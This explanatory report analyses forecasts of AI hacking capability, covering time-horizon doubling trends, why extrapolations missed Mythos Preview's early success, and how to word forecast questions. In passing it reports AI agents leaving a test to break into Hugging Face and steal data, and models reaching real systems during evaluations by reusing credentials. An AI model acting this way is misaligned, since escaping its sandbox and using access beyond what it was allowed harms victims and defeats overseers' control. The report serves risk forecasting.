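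A single curve gives a different horizon for every success rate. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that its 50% horizon was five times as long. The rest of the curve would then be:

| Length of task for an expert | Sonnet 4.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 80 minutes | 50% |
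| 3.6 hours | 30% |
| 20 hours | 9% |

On these numbers, a model with a 16-minute horizon would complete a 20-hour task about once in eleven attempts. The estimates in the lower rows depend heavily on the assumed slope, and few tests include enough long tasks to check it. Even so, an 80% horizon is a poor guide to when a model will first complete a long task.

### Published doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of AI models on hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and 80% success rates. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, using the 80% horizon since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either trend implied. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of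 a faster trend.

AISI's narrow suite is no longer much help with that question, because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solves them all. The human times are also uncertain, because experts completed just over a third of the tasks under timed conditions and AISI relies on estimates for the rest. The February figure does not depend heavily on any one model, though, and stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

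In mid-2025, Peters found a doubling time of about five months. He combined five sets of tasks, with individual tasks that would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours, and found that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. He paid for the study himself, so each model had one attempt at each task and at most 25 actions in a CTF challenge. Only one of the five sets included measured human completion times. A small OpenAI model, o4-mini, slightly outperformed larger ones, but Peters thought this was most likely noise. He later noted that all of his longer tasks were CTFs, which cover only a narrow part of real hacking.

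Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts to measure AI models' offensive cyber capabilities, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It estimated each model's 50% horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks the model completes half the time. It found that this horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, developers would need ten months to achieve the same increase through better models.

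Joining the horizons from these two studies into one trend would be a mistake. Going from six minutes in June 2025 to three hours in February 2026 takes nearly five doublings in eight months, or one in less than two months, which is faster than either study found. Much of the difference between the horizons probably comes from the tests. Peters allowed very few actions and took some of his human times from the first teams to solve each challenge in international competitions, who work much faster than a typical professional.

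Software tasks are a useful comparison because more people have studied them. In January, METR (2026) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole period it covered, but every 131 days since 2023. By November, the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In the same paper, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

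| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | Hacking | 50% | About 5 months | 5 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 3 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | 4.3 months (since 2023) | 7 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 months (since late 2024) | 6 times |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 50% | 5.7 months (since 2024) | 4 times |
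| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Mostly software | 50% | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Estimates that cover only recent years tend to show faster growth, so the starting date matters. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% software horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is close to AISI's own figure for hacking. The two fields therefore seem to be advancing at similar speeds, although their horizons may differ a lot. In 2025, the hacking horizon was six minutes by Peters's estimate, while the software horizon was about an hour.

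Doubling times are also more reliable than horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the horizons shift together and the slope stays the same, but the trend reaches a given task length at a different date. At 4.7 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts that date by nearly six months.

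ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might affect the doubling time as well. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and progress would have been faster than the trend suggests.

### From 16 minutes to 20 hours

To extrapolate, a forecaster counts the doublings between the current horizon and the target length, then multiplies by the doubling time:

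months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes. That is 75 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes, and it takes 6.2 doublings to grow by a factor of 75. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so the trends give these dates:

| Doubling time | Months needed | Date reached |
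|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 50 | November 2029 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 36 | September 2028 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 29 | March 2028 |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 22 | August 2027 |

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. A forecast based on AISI's November 2025 figure would have been more than three and a half years too late, and even the fastest published trend gives a date 16 months too late. The time horizon would have had to double every five weeks to get from 16 minutes to 20 hours in seven months.

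### Why the extrapolated date was so late

Part of the error comes from comparing different success rates. The extrapolation gives a date for 80% success, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. The illustrative curve, which assumes that the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, gives Sonnet 4.5 a 30% horizon of 3.6 hours. That is 2.5 doublings short of 20 hours, so at 4.7 months per doubling the forecast wait falls from 29 months to 12. If the 50% horizon is only three times the 80% horizon, the wait falls only to 17 months.

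The token budgets also differ. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task when measuring its trend and 100 million, 40 times as many, in its tests on The Last Ones. In the Lyptus study, giving one model five times the tokens multiplied its horizon by 3.4. If that relationship held up to 40 times the tokens, the horizon would grow about 16-fold, which is four doublings, or 19 months of progress at AISI's February rate.

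These two adjustments can't both be right for Sonnet 4.5. Together they add up to nearly eight doublings, more than the 6.2 that separate 16 minutes from 20 hours, so Sonnet 4.5 should have completed The Last Ones about as often as Mythos Preview did. But no model completed it before Mythos Preview. The token adjustment is probably the larger mistake, because models released before November 2025 gained little from big budgets. The range may also be harder than its 20 hours suggest, since an agent has to pass all 32 steps to complete it.

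Starting from Sonnet 4.5 made the date even later. AISI fits its curve to the most capable models of each period, and Sonnet 4.5 was not one of the best at hacking. If the best model in September 2025 had twice Sonnet 4.5's horizon, the forecast included one unnecessary doubling, which added 4.7 or 8 months depending on the doubling time.

An error in the estimate of how long an expert needs changes the forecast only slightly. Using AISI's original estimate of 14 hours for The Last Ones, instead of 20, makes the forecast date about two months earlier than March 2028.

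The planted route limits what the result shows about real companies, but it does not explain why the range was completed early, because the 20 hours already apply to the range with that route in place. An expert might need far longer to attack a comparable network without a planted route. If the work took 200 hours, the trend would need another 3.3 doublings, or 16 months at AISI's February rate. The same extrapolation can therefore give a date that is too late for the test and too early for a real intrusion. Expert working hours are also a poor measure of some stages, such as remaining unnoticed in a network for a month, which may take little work but still be difficult.

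Progress also sped up considerably. At 4.7 months per doubling, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have grown to only about 45 minutes by April 2026. By May, the newer version of Mythos Preview was solving tasks of eight to twelve hours on every attempt, under the same token limit. Those tasks come from the suite AISI used to calculate the trend, so neither a larger token budget nor a planted route can explain the difference.

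A forecaster can't say precisely how much each cause contributed, because the effects of the success rate and token budget depend on the unknown shape of the curve, and because newer models make better use of tokens. AISI warned that its curve was "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Forecasts of whole attacks are safer if they start from results on similar whole attacks, at the success rate and budget that an attacker would accept. There are few of these results, so the forecast should be a wide range of dates.

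### NCSC's 2025 assessment

Government analysts and individual experts have also made dated predictions, some of which can now be compared with events. One of the clearest is in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025. The report said it was "unlikely" that anyone would develop fully automated, advanced attacks covering the whole chain in the period "to 2027", and that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". On the scale that UK intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25–35%.

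Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents left a test, broke into Hugging Face and took private data with no human directing them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In November, Google described a deliberate attack that its analysts believe AI ran from start to finish.

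Whether the forecast failed depends on what "advanced" means, and NCSC did not define it. The Hugging Face agents found new flaws and combined them, but they were noisy and careless, and nobody had meant them to attack. If "advanced" means a deliberate operation of the quality expected from a leading state, the public record contains no clear example. "To 2027" is also ambiguous, since the period could end at the start or end of that year.

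A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If NCSC's "unlikely" means 30%, its forecast scores 0.49 on the broad reading, under which the event happened, and 0.09 on the narrow one, under which it didn't. Whether the forecast did much better or much worse than always answering 50% therefore depends on a definition that nobody settled beforehand.

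Even on the broad reading, one event does not prove that 30% was a bad estimate, because events with a 30% probability happen three times in ten. The statement that skilled people would need to stay in the loop, which had no probability attached, has fared worse. But NCSC warned in the same document that "technical surprise is likely".

NCSC also expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods rather than creating new ones, and this judgement has held up well. In November 2026 it still saw no new kinds of weakness in AI-assisted attacks. According to Martin, it also said the tools these AI agents used gave attackers no new capability.

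### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published early that year, stated that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", as TechInformed quotes it. It also said that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people.

Both statements describe the situation at the time of writing, though a reader could easily use them as forecasts. The first can be checked against the public record. It was consistent with the best-known case then, the espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025, in which human operators approved the main steps. The Hugging Face intrusion made that statement out of date by July.

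The second forecast is harder to check because it doesn't say what success rate counts as "reliably." Mythos Preview completed three of ten runs in April, which did not contradict the forecast. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, which contradicted it at least for a simulated network with no security team.

To support the second statement, the report listed failures that researchers had seen in agents, such as running irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of an operation and failing to recover from simple errors. The Hugging Face agents often showed the first two failures but still completed an intrusion.

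### AISI's revisions

AI agents have improved faster than AISI expected. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time, and two models beat the new estimate within months. Zero Energy then lasted much less time than AISI had expected, as Shanklin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. According to Thesis9, AISI says it has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards in 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

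If a forecaster makes full use of the evidence each time, later revisions should go up about as often as down. A run of upward revisions suggests the forecasts were reacting too slowly. The evidence is limited because there have been only a few revisions, and the same small group of models caused most of them. Still, a forecaster who relied on AISI's published trends would have predicted too late a date each time, so it would be reasonable to give more weight to dates earlier than the latest trend implies.

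### Forecasts of software horizons

Forecasts about software tasks are useful here because they are numerical. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

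Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had few tasks that long.

Cotra's first forecast gave a clear number and date, but it is hard to score because the test changed before the deadline. The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median, but METR measured it on a new and harder set of tasks, so it doesn't show what the same models would have scored on the old ones.

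*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth, which it put at about tenfold a year, would "likely return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027". It argued that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and could not keep increasing it so fast. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November also equals tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, though the prediction extends through 2027.

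### Warnings about the number of attacks

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform cyber operations. Martin quotes the alliance as saying, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The alliance did not say what would count as a fundamental transformation, so believers and sceptics could both claim to have been right.

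By late September, software companies were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. When NCSC's chief executive warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents on 3 November, experts still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, NCSC reported a marked rise that had begun in September. This delay suggests that a forecaster should wait some months before deciding that a predicted increase has not happened.

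Forecasters could check the November warning against NCSC's own counts. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that in the year to 31 August 2026 NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports of attacks, supported the victims in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. A forecaster could ask whether the 80 will at least double in the following year. Such a rise would be evidence of more harm but not necessarily of more autonomy, since people could be directing every attack.

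NCSC has also made predictions to 2028 and published a new assessment for that period, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). In its annual review, it says attackers are "highly likely" (80–90%) to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. It gives the same probability that China, Russia and other states will "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" by then.

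The ransomware prediction is easier to check because it describes a single event, although someone would have to decide how much AI makes malware "AI-powered". The other prediction is harder to check because "routinely" is vaguer and states rarely admit to such operations. Both could come true even if a person directed every attack, so neither should be used as a forecast of end-to-end autonomy.

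The SaferAI study has a different limitation. Its experts estimated how likely attacks were to succeed at given levels of AI ability, but not when AI would reach those levels.

### How to word a forecast question

Most of these disputes come from wording, and a forecaster can prevent many of them in advance. The starting point, objective, defences, human help and success rate define what an agent has to do. A question also needs to say which AI systems qualify, what evidence will settle it, when it closes and what happens in awkward cases. For the pump company, a strict version might be:

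| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Starting point | The agent knows the company's name and has no login details or foothold |
| Objective | Copy a named set of design files to a computer outside the network |
| Defences | Current updates, a second proof of identity at login, and a security team that can shut the agent out |
| Human help | None after the start; testers may supply tools beforehand |
| Success rate | At least five of ten attempts |
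| AI system | Any model, released or not, with any scaffold and number of agents; safeguards off; computing costs of up to $10,000 per attempt |
| Evidence | A report from AISI or CAISI on a simulated network |
| Dates | Test completed by 31 December 2027; report published by 30 June 2028 |
| Awkward cases | An attempt does not count if a fault gives the agent extra access; the question is void if neither institute runs such a test |

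The entry on AI systems matters because the options differ so much. A capability may appear first in an unreleased model, as with the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. About 700 agents joined that attack, so a question limited to one agent could have a different answer from one about a group. A forecaster interested in ordinary criminals would instead specify a model that anyone can obtain, with its normal safeguards on unless its weights are public.

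Separate dates for the event and the report allow for delays in publication. The public learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened. A question that closed in July and counted only published cases would have excluded that breach, although it had already taken place.

The rule for a void question covers the case where no institute builds the test. Without it, the question resolves "no", and readers may conclude that agents failed. Forecasters would also have to include the chance that nobody runs the test, which is unrelated to what agents can do. A question that relies on a benchmark score should specify the version and what happens if the evaluators replace it. Such a rule would have made Cotra's forecast much easier to score.

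A forecasting question about real attacks needs different evidence, because criminals will not publish the results of ten attempts. It could require the victim, the model's developer or a government agency to publish logs or a technical account showing that an agent got from outside the network to the stolen data without human intervention. It should also specify whether accidents count. The Hugging Face incident would qualify if they did, but not if the question required a human attacker to have chosen the target.

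The probability of a "yes" is roughly the chance that such an attack happens multiplied by the chance that, if it does, someone detects it and publishes adequate evidence before the deadline. A forecaster who thinks the attack is 80% likely and sees a 50% chance that it would be documented should answer 40%. Someone who sees only the 40% might mistake it for doubt about what agents can do, so it helps to publish the two estimates separately.
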